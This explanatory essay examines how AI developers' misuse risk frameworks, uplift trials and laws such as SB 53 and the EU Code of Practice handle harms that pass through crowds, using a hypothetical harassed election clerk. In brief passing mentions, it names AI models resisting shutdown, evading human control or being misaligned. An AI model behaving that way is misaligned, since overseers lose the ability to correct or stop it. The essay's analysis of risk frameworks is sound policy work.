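# Counting diffuse, crowd-mediated harms in AI misuse risk assessments

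## Direct misuse and harm that passes through crowds

In AI safety, misuse means using an AI system with the intent to cause harm. Companies that build the most capable models check for misuse risks before release, focusing on whether a model could help an individual or small group produce a biological or chemical weapon or break into critical computer systems. Few people can do these things today. A model that taught novices what only specialists know would increase that number, and a single successful attack could kill thousands of people.

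Crowd-mediated harm reaches its victim through the separate choices of many people whom the instigator does not direct. The instigator is the person, group or system whose message or tool prompts the crowd to act, intentionally or not. For example, someone might publish an accusation, a doctored picture or an easy-to-use tool. Most people who come across it do nothing, some send an insult, fewer send a threat, and very rarely one of them attacks. AI may be involved at the start, even if the person who does the worst damage never used it. People disagree about whether developers should count such harms when they assess misuse.

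### How developers assess misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within the American standards agency NIST, describes the procedure in detail. Assessors start with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI to do harm and how. The Institute calls this a "threat profile" and includes in it the actor, the sequence of tasks the actor must complete, the model's usefulness for each task, and the resulting harm. Listing the tasks matters because a model usually helps with only some of them. A would-be poisoner still needs chemicals, equipment and a way to spread the poison, and controls on materials may do more to prevent the attack than any limit on what a chatbot will explain. For each threat model, assessors estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, compared with what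 the same actor could do using existing tools.

Then they test what the model can do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates three kinds of evidence: whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. Quick tests, such as exam questions, come early. If they cannot rule out the danger, the Institute recommends slower, more realistic ones, up to experiments in which people work on a task with the model's help.

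Developers use the results in a decision rule. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the rules of the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and describes them as "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. For biology, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that developers have converged on a threshold based on help to non-experts, which a model crosses when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled attacker needs. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous exchanges, and limiting who gets access. Testers try to break these safeguards before release, and the developer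 watches for misuse afterwards. Developers reserve these thresholds and safeguards for risks that they regard as severe and large in scale.

### What uplift measures

The quantity at the centre of these assessments is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task when they have the AI, compared with the tools they would otherwise use:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success with baseline tools)

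P stands for probability, and the baseline is what a determined person can already do with search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. If a novice has a 5% chance of success that way and an 8% chance with the model, the uplift is three percentage points. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to divide the second figure by the first, which here gives 1.6. A ratio lets them compare tasks scored on different scales. It is infinite when the baseline is zero, which they treat as a warning because the model then lets the user do something they could not do before. But a ratio hides the baseline, since a rise from one in a million to five in a million and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold.

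Organisations use "uplift" more loosely than either formula suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research institute RAND applied the word to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute used it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant differences between versions of a model. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), companies' safety frameworks that call for an uplift study largely specify non-expert participants, a task that amounts to reliably producing and deploying a weapon, and a gain that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

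Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they brought 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to a site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received goals, an inventory of materials (some of them irrelevant) and unlimited attempts at each task, but no protocol. There were five tasks: precise pipetting, measuring RNA, and three that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, namely growing human cells, assembling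 DNA and producing virus particles. The researchers preregistered completion of all three as their main outcome. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI finished the sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By the formula above, uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and met that standard. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74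 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial assigned access to the AI at random, so researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI rather than to talent or enthusiasm. Its main weakness was that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the main result does not prove that AI made no difference. The upper end of the pooled estimate is more useful, since it makes a very large effect on novices unlikely for those models and that amount of practice. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's co-authors, writes in an essay for the evaluation group METR (2026) that the study directly tested only one threat model, the novice at the laboratory bench, and that four new frontier models came out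 while it was running. He also notes that participants may have been slow to learn to use the AI well, in which case a more practised user could do more than the trial's results indicate.

Results can vary greatly between tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that could be worked through on a computer. The models working alone often outperformed the novices they were helping. Measured uplift therefore depends on the task and the users as much as on the model.

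Uplift is also not the same as risk, because a skilled novice still needs a motive, materials and some luck. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial to go with a twofold rise in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The more serious limit for harm that passes through a crowd is that such a trial compares individuals who each succeed or fail at their own task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats spillover, where one participant's use of AI affects another's result, as a threat to a trial's validity. But crowd-mediated harm happens through this kind of influence of one person on another.

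### Three structures of crowd-mediated harm

In the simplest structure, a speaker portrays a person or group as an enemy to a large audience, and a rare listener attacks. This is usually called stochastic terrorism, which means public demonisation that makes violence by someone in the audience more likely, though nobody can say who will act or when. The speaker may want the violence, not care about it, or be appalled by it. The attacker is an intervening actor, a person who freely chooses to act between the first cause and the harm. Even if each listener is very unlikely to attack, a large enough audience can make the total risk worth worrying about.

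In a harassment wave, by contrast, many people each do a small wrong to one target within a short time. A hostile message takes a few seconds to write, and its sender may think of it as deserved criticism. Many such messages break no law. The target receives all of them, along with any threats and disclosures of private details, and cannot tell which threats are serious. A moderator who reviews the messages one at a time may see little more than rudeness.

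Many users can also turn the same tool on different victims. The clearest case is "nudify" apps, which convert an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites schools that have found pupils using them on classmates, mostly girls, and a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had made sexual images of them without consent. This structure is the closest to ordinary misuse. Each user intends the harm and operates the AI personally, and each gets uplift from it, since a teenager who could not have edited such a picture by hand can now produce one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft lists such images among the misuses it covers. The harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many acts, victims or dates that no single event shows its full size. Adding up the cases is difficult because victims are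 often reluctant to report and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain scarce.

| Structure | Actors | Intent | Timing | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct uplift | One person or a small group | The AI user means the harm | Preparation, then usually one event | The event is conspicuous, and investigators can ask what the AI contributed |
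| One speaker, a rare attacker | A speaker, an audience and usually one attacker | The attacker means the harm; the speaker may not | Unpredictable, if an attack comes at all | The attack is conspicuous; its link to the message is hard to prove |
| Many people, one target | Hundreds or thousands of senders | Mixed, from rebuke to terror | A short burst | The target sees the whole; each sender sees a fragment |
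| Many users, many victims | Many users acting separately | Each user means harm to their own victim | Continuous, with no obvious beginning | Mostly private; the scale shows only in surveys and other counts |

Existing catalogues of AI risk do include misuses that lead to these harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, and its heading for malicious use covers propaganda at scale and humiliating sexual imagery as well as weapons. It sorts the causes of each risk by whether a human or an AI is responsible, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. But it has no category for how many people have to act, so one person building a weapon and ten thousand people hounding a stranger can both be classified as human, intentional and after release.

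### Looking past the last step

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. One of their examples is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better vision would not have helped much. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they worried that a jumpy car would compare badly with its competitors while the project's future was in doubt. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

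They were thinking mainly of competition between states and between firms, which can produce harm that nobody intends. Crowd-mediated harm differs somewhat, since there is often a malicious person at one end of the chain and sometimes at both, but the point about the last step still holds. The target of a harassment wave would not notice if one member were silenced. A search of an arrested attacker's computer might find no AI use, even if a fabricated video persuaded him to act. The narrower view still has some merit, because the last person in the chain made a free choice, and a developer can write a far clearer rule against nerve-agent recipes than against angry political speech.

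In a hypothetical case, someone uses an AI video generator to fabricate footage that accuses a named election clerk of fraud. Five million people see it, and the clerk receives 20,000 hostile messages and 400 threats. An attack is possible but hasn't happened yet. The example omits the political parties of the clerk and the video-maker because they don't change its structure.

The messages and threats form a harassment wave, and the possible attack would also make this a case of one speaker and a rare attacker. If other people used the same generator against clerks in other towns, there would also be many users and many victims. In a conventional threat model, the actor would be the video-maker, and the tasks would be writing the script, generating the footage and posting it. An uplift study could test whether volunteers produce a more convincing fake with the generator than with ordinary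 editing software. But the clerk is harmed only after those tasks are finished, through the actions of people the threat model doesn't include.

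## What current risk frameworks count and what they leave out

The largest AI companies write their own safety frameworks, and California and the European Union now regulate what those frameworks must cover. Several of these rules include a category for manipulation, the closest match for the clerk's case, but their definitions differ, and few connect it to the decision to release a model.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

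OpenAI used to treat persuasion as one of its main risks. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI graded each model from low to critical in every category. A model rated critical for persuasion could produce output that would convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still scored above medium in any category with safeguards in place, so persuasion alone could have held up a launch.

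In April 2025 the company published a second version and took persuasion out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To join this list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
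- Severe: at least one believable threat model in the area ends in severe harm.
- Net new: with the tools of about 2021, nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms.

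OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion does not meet the criteria and because many of the problems persuasion raises "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital media came from, and its support for bills on the subject in Florida and California. OpenAI still forbids political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and still investigates influence operations, in which governments or other groups covertly try to sway the public.

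Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe noted that persuasion had stopped being a core risk and become a matter for usage rules and public policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also criticised the change. Some details of OpenAI's text support the critics, because its appeal to society-wide solutions would apply equally to risks that the company kept. If a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI would halt development until it had adequate safeguards, and it would also contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. For hacking, it promises to help with cyberdefence policy. In both cases, OpenAI treats action by the rest of society as an addition to its own safeguards.

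OpenAI placed persuasion outside its framework altogether, although it could have made it a Research Category. The second version of the framework introduced these categories for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there and committed to developing threat models and tests for everything on the list. If the problem with persuasion was that nobody could yet measure the risk well, it would have been a natural candidate for the list.

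### The clerk's case and the five criteria

To meet OpenAI's plausibility criterion, a risk needs a path to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, such as thousands of deaths. The path from a fake video to threats against a clerk seems easy to establish. The video makes people angry, angry people write to the clerk, and some of them make threats. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough, but frightening one clerk falls far short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

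The case could reach that scale only by repetition. If, for illustration, one such campaign in a thousand ended in a killing, it would take two million campaigns to kill 2,000 people. OpenAI's definition doesn't require the deaths to come from one event, so a total that built up over years could count, but it is still implausible that two million clerks would be targeted. Fewer campaigns would be needed if "grave injury" includes lasting psychological damage, which OpenAI neither includes nor excludes. If one target in ten suffered such damage, 20,000 campaigns would be enough.

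Measurement is harder. Testers can check how realistic a model's fakes are and how many people believe them, but the harm to the clerk also depended on who shared the video, how the platform ranked it and how suspicious people already were about the election. An equally convincing fake of a clerk in the next county might have had forty views, and no test of the model could have shown in advance which video would spread. Biological tests also leave out a good deal, including whether a newly skilled novice wants to hurt people, but they do measure something the attacker has to get right. By contrast, even a crude fake can start a harassment wave.

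Whether the harm is net new depends on how it is described. In 2021, people could already send an official 20,000 hostile messages, but an amateur with no editing skills could not, in an afternoon and for a few dollars, produce convincing footage of that official committing a crime. OpenAI's wording allows the second description, because an outcome can qualify as new if the cost or the kind of actor is new. The clerk's case fits this criterion fairly well.

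It does less well on the last criterion. The clerk feels the threats at once, and if someone attacks, no remedy will undo it. But at the scale OpenAI has in mind, the harm would accumulate gradually, so there would be time for platforms to take videos down, police to protect targets, and journalists to expose a fake. A defender of OpenAI's decision could reasonably say that the criterion is meant to screen out slow harms with several available remedies. A critic could reply that remedies only help if somebody applies them, and that a correction does little for a clerk who has already resigned and moved house.

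A single case like the clerk's fails OpenAI's criteria, mainly on severity, and a large class of such cases would have trouble meeting the measurement criterion. The dispute about persuasion remains open, however, because OpenAI applies the criteria to a whole area of capability, which needs only one believable route to severe harm. Persuasion might qualify because a model could talk a general into an irreversible decision, even if harassment fell far short of the threshold. OpenAI would then presumably design its tests around cases like the general's, and the results would reveal little about harm to people like the clerk.

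The safeguards have a similar gap. OpenAI plans for two main sources of severe harm: malicious users who exploit the model, and misaligned models, which cause harm themselves by behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. The video-maker is a malicious user, and a refusal might well have stopped him. But once he has posted the footage, monitoring his account further achieves little, because the people who threaten the clerk may never have used an OpenAI product.

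### A category without tiers

A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for the risks it considers most serious. The newer document covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI counts influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion or democratic institutions as manipulation. The fake about the clerk could count as election interference, but it fits less well if the video-maker worked alone and his viewers never coordinated with him or one another.

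OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks. A model reaches the second CBRN tier, for example, when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reaches a new tier may need further protection before release. For manipulation, OpenAI provides a short note instead of tiers. It calls its approach to this risk exploratory because the field is so new and, unlike for the other risks, does not yet estimate how probable or severe the harm might be.

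Newness cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and published them anyway. OpenAI's more substantial argument is that monitoring after release works better here than testing beforehand. This has some force for harm that passes through crowds, because the harm depends on which fakes spread and whom people attack, and a company can only observe that once the model is in use. OpenAI's incident procedure draws on user reports, the press and activity outside its own platforms, so the company could in principle detect a wave of harassment that its account monitoring would miss.

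The drawback is that monitoring starts only once the harm has begun. OpenAI also gives no figure for how much manipulation it would have to find before restricting a model, so it is hard to know what the monitoring commits the company to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies' safety practices, recommends more generally that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable, grade them by risk and let outsiders enforce them.

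### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a new threshold for harmful manipulation. A company representative quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) said the company had developed new evaluations of this capability, including some with human participants.

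Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, dated 17 April, harmful manipulation level 1, which the company labels exploratory, applies to a model able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The model must do this "over the course of interactions with the model", and the result must reasonably be "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

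The phrase about interactions excludes most of the clerk's case, because the five million people who watched the video didn't have to interact with the model that produced it. Google DeepMind (2026) confirmed this reading in March by describing the level as concerning direct interactions between humans and AI. The company's general definition of the risk covers any misuse of a model with strong manipulative abilities that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm. A fake seen by millions might fall under that definition, but the company uses the narrower wording to decide when to apply safeguards.

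Google DeepMind has a full procedure for the manipulation it covers. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level to warn staff before a model reaches that level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If it reaches the critical level, they must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve the safety case before any general release. A bad result on manipulation can therefore delay a model, as it could at OpenAI before April 2025.

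Google DeepMind puts no number on "severe", so it is less clear how bad the result would have to be. The new version adds a lower grade, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe, which fits the clerk's 400 threats fairly well. So far the company has set these levels only for CBRN and for models that might evade human control, though it may add more as its understanding of the threats develops.

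Google DeepMind also recommends how well developers should protect the weights of a model that reaches each level. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can strip out its safeguards.) For manipulation, it recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups but nothing stronger, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This recommendation is about theft and is not a general judgement of the risk from manipulation. Even so, the assumption that harm develops slowly fits a loss of public trust, which may take years, better than a wave of harassment, which can start overnight.

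The company has applied the manipulation level to real models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes the harm of being manipulated, which injures a person's autonomy, from the harms that follow, such as lost money, physical injury, psychological damage or weakened democracy. The framework counts only the second kind. In tests, Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models did, and it stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again includes a full assessment of manipulation, but its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cybersecurity and CBRN. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside CBRN and cybersecurity.

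These assessments infer low risk from limited capability, which works better for weapons than for harms carried out by crowds. Google DeepMind considers a model safe enough to release if it has reached none of the capability levels, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to a serious harm. A model that cannot guide a novice through making a virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic. But a model does not need to be very persuasive to set off a harassment wave. If people already distrust the target, a mediocre fake may be enough, and the size of the wave will depend far more on the audience than on the quality of the fake.

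The tool may also be out of scope. Google DeepMind defines frontier models as those whose general reasoning and agentic abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to frontier models and to agents that mark a substantial advance. A specialised video generator would probably meet neither definition, although a general model that can also make videos might. The "nudify" apps that pupils use on classmates are even further from what either company had in mind.

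Another difficulty is that companies take one another's products into account. When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it considers what other public models can do. If a rival already offers the same capability with weaker safeguards, releasing one more model probably adds little marginal harm (expected harm with the AI available minus expected harm without it). This is reasonable for any single release, but if ten companies offer similar video generators, each can truthfully argue that the clerk's tormentor would have used one of the other nine, and nobody is answerable for their combined effect. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment when a competitor releases a dangerous model, but it promises to announce the change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

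### Anthropic's separate treatment of catastrophes and other harms

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a version of the same problem when explaining its own framework. It argues that total risk depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the world may become less safe. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

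Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Destabilization could include some diffuse harms. For example, elections might become hard to run if officials across a country resigned because of threats. But the policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic recommends that developers show that their AI does not make single users or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation does not cover crowds, which are larger than such teams and whose members do not set out to cause a catastrophe.

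Anthropic says openly that it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophes it considers most important. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. In April 2025 it also published a broader approach to harms, which covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects as well as effects on people's autonomy. These categories include most of what happens to the clerk, such as the fear, the cost of moving house and the difficulty of finding a successor. Staff consider, among other things, how likely a harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and how directly the technology causes it. The approach helps staff weigh such harms and choose safeguards, but it does not specify how much harassment would prevent a release.

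Under Claude's constitution, a public document in which Anthropic describes the values and judgement it wants the model to have, Claude should also consider whether it would contribute to a harm directly or be a distant cause of it. It should generally be more cautious about harm it does itself than about harm that other people freely choose to do. If Claude wrote a script for a user that falsely accused a named clerk of fraud, it would be writing the lie itself but would be a distant cause of any threats that followed. Giving less weight to distant harms makes sense for most requests, since few people want an assistant that refuses to criticise officials in case a reader turns violent.

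But the constitution also contains reasoning that suits crowds. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send it the same message, and to choose the best response to the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse them even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, would use the answer to do harm. The same reasoning applies to a rare attacker in a large audience. Anthropic applies it to the people who write to Claude, and covering crowd-mediated harms would require extending it to the people who see what those users publish.

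### Single incidents and lists of behaviour in the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a "single incident". In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft.

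Fifty casualties is a far lower bar than OpenAI's thousands. For crowd-mediated harm, the requirement of a single incident matters more.

| Rule | Smallest harm that counts | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses | Yes, where those figures apply |
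| Google DeepMind, manipulation level 1 | "Severe", with no figure | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Most severe harms, with no figure | Not stated |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage | Yes |

An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which could have let a prosecutor or regulator add together the victims of a long campaign against many clerks. Under the final wording, they would have to argue that hundreds of separate attacks, by people who had never met, were one incident. Lawmakers may have had good reason to prefer the narrower text, since an incident has a date and a place, and investigators can find out what the model contributed to it. It is harder to decide which harms belong to a course of conduct, and a developer could be held responsible for a general rise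 in hostility that has many causes.

Restoring the earlier phrase would not bring the clerk's case within the law, even if the harassment led to 51 deaths in one night, because the video generator did none of the things the law lists. It did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a person decided to make and publish the footage.

European rules go further. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which include serious negative effects on public safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show they comply, explains how to assess these risks. Appendix 1.1 of the Code lists the broad types of risk signatories should consider and mentions hateful and radicalising content. Appendix 1.4 lists the four specific risks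 every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

A developer that signs the Code must therefore consider hateful content, but it can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. It must always fully assess manipulation, which the Code describes as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This description fits the video about the clerk better than Google DeepMind's wording does, because the video deceived a large population and changed what thousands of people did.

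Even so, the category of manipulation fits harm by crowds poorly. A person can set off a wave of harassment without deceiving anybody, by publishing a true story and its subject's home address. Someone who uses AI to write a hundred threats to one target is not distorting the beliefs of a population, and neither is a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate. Conversely, an AI that persuades lonely users to hand over their savings is clearly manipulative, but involves no crowd. A developer could assess manipulation thoroughly and still miss much of the harassment that its model makes easier.

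### What usage policies cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid their users to harass people or incite violence, whether or not their frameworks for catastrophic risk cover these harms. They enforce these rules by training models to refuse, scanning for abuse and closing accounts. Using their products to fabricate the video of the clerk would break these rules.

For many purposes a usage policy works better than a risk framework. It covers harm to a single victim, so the company can act without evidence that thousands of people will suffer. Staff can revise it when a new form of abuse appears. Developers also don't have to delay a useful model because of what strangers might do after a political argument. Many people would not want a company to make that decision.

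A policy is weaker where each act is small or looks innocent. A comedian and someone organising a harassment campaign may use identical words to request a satirical sketch of a public official. The company can punish the user it catches, but it has no control over the thousands who respond. A ban on harassment is also no guide to how much harassment to expect from a new model, since the rule would be the same whether users broke it ten times a year or ten million.

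For biological weapons, the companies also forecast the added danger and tie the release decision to a threshold. Google DeepMind does something similar for manipulation in direct conversation. The frameworks have no equivalent for harm that reaches its victim through a crowd. If a developer learned that people had used its video generator in hundreds of campaigns like the one against the clerk, it could comply fully with its own rules by closing every account responsible. The rules would not require it to decide whether the total harm was acceptable.

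## Stochastic terrorism: from public speech to violence by a stranger

Of the things that could happen to the clerk, a killing by someone who watched the video is closest to the harm that safety frameworks count. It would be a case of stochastic terrorism, a term that comes from insurance and at first had little to do with speech. In statistics, a stochastic process has a random element, and its results follow an overall pattern even though nobody can predict them individually.

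### From insurance to political speech

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers needed a way to price terrorism cover. In *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, the risk analyst Gordon Woo (2002) argued that they could do this without predicting the next attack. Analysts can estimate the chance that a set of buildings in California will suffer earthquake losses above a given amount in a year, even though no seismologist can say when the next large earthquake will hit. Woo applied this reasoning in a "stochastic terrorism model" of the timing of al-Qaeda attacks causing more than $1 billion in losses or 500 deaths.

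Elsewhere in the paper, Woo warned about people scattered around the world, with no long history of radical links, who might turn to violence after hearing calls to jihad on radio, television or the internet. Security services would struggle to identify them in advance. This is close to what "stochastic terrorism" means today, but Woo did not connect it to his model or estimate how much such calls added to the risk.

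The current meaning of "stochastic terrorism" comes from a definition that a blogger using the pseudonym G2geek posted on the American political site Daily Kos in January 2011. G2geek defined it as the use of mass communications to "stir up random lone wolves" to commit violent acts that are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable", and considered the speaker the terrorist and the attacker only an instrument. The post was partisan, comparing the methods of Osama bin Laden with those of three conservative hosts on Fox News. In a follow-up, *Stochastic Terrorism G2Geek replies*, G2Geek (2014) compared the idea to tornado forecasting, where meteorologists can be fairly sure that a storm will produce a tornado but cannot say where until one begins to form.

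The criminologists Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij brought the term into academic work with their 2017 book on lone-wolf terrorism. They kept the phrase about predictability and wrote of mass media provoking ideologically motivated violence. The meaning then widened, and Popula's *four notes on stochastic terrorism* (2019) observed that some people no longer required mass media and used the term for any "public demonization of a person or group" that might lead to violence. The encyclopaedia article *Stochastic terrorism* cites a count of 22 uses in Google Scholar up to 2019 and 108 between 2020 and 2022, many of them about Donald Trump.

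Molly Amman, a retired FBI profiler, and J. Reid Meloy, a forensic psychologist, published a psychological analysis of stochastic terrorism in 2021. *Incitement to Violence and Stochastic Terrorism* (Amman and Meloy, 2024) then compared the concept with the legal one of incitement. Their later chapter, *Stochastic Terrorism and the Authoritarian Mindset*, defines stochastic terrorism as an act of violence by an unknown person, triggered by rhetoric that demonises the target. They use the term for the attack, whereas G2geek had used it for the speech, and this change affects whether anyone can test the idea.

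### How speech could lead to an attack

Amman and Meloy describe a process that begins when a public figure or organisation portrays a person or group as a grave threat. The speaker often presents their own side as special and persecuted. The message may be a sweeping declaration, a joke about violence or a plain description of the problem, and the speaker seldom tells anyone to hurt the target.

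News outlets and social media users then repeat the message. Repetition brings in new listeners and exposes the same listeners to the accusation many times, which Amman and Meloy think gradually dehumanises the target. The video of the clerk has reached five million people, but most of them saw it only once. The case would be closer to the pattern Amman and Meloy describe if commentators kept repeating the accusation for months.

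A few listeners conclude that the threat is so close and so serious that only force can stop it. Amman and Meloy argue that these listeners see an attack as self-defence, so even people who think of themselves as non-violent can take part without feeling any contradiction. One of their examples is the "Pizzagate" attack of 2016, in which a man who believed a false story that children were being abused in a Washington pizzeria took a rifle there to rescue them.

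A person who thinks this way still needs the will and the means to act. Amman and Meloy cite research in which three kinds of behaviour distinguished terrorist attackers from others who had worried the security services: preparing for an attack, identifying as a soldier for a cause, and believing that violence was the only option left. In *Stochastic terrorism*, Angove (2024) lists other influences researchers have found, including mental health, past violence and social ties, and notes that no single path or profile fits all lone attackers. He therefore distrusts accounts that treat a political speech as if it were a command.

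After the attack, the speaker can deny responsibility, and vague language makes this easier because the speaker can insist on a more innocent reading. Amman and Meloy's oldest example is Henry II of England, who in 1170 complained to his household that nobody would deliver him from a "turbulent priest". Four knights rode to Canterbury to arrest Archbishop Thomas Becket and killed him when he refused to come quietly. Historians do not know what the king intended, which makes the story a good example of deniability. However, it is a poor example of the statistical part of the idea, because Henry was talking to a small group of dependants who had every reason to please him.

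Denials can also be honest. A speaker who hopes for violence and one who would be horrified by it may use the same words. American incitement law usually covers neither speaker, because it requires intent and imminent lawless action.

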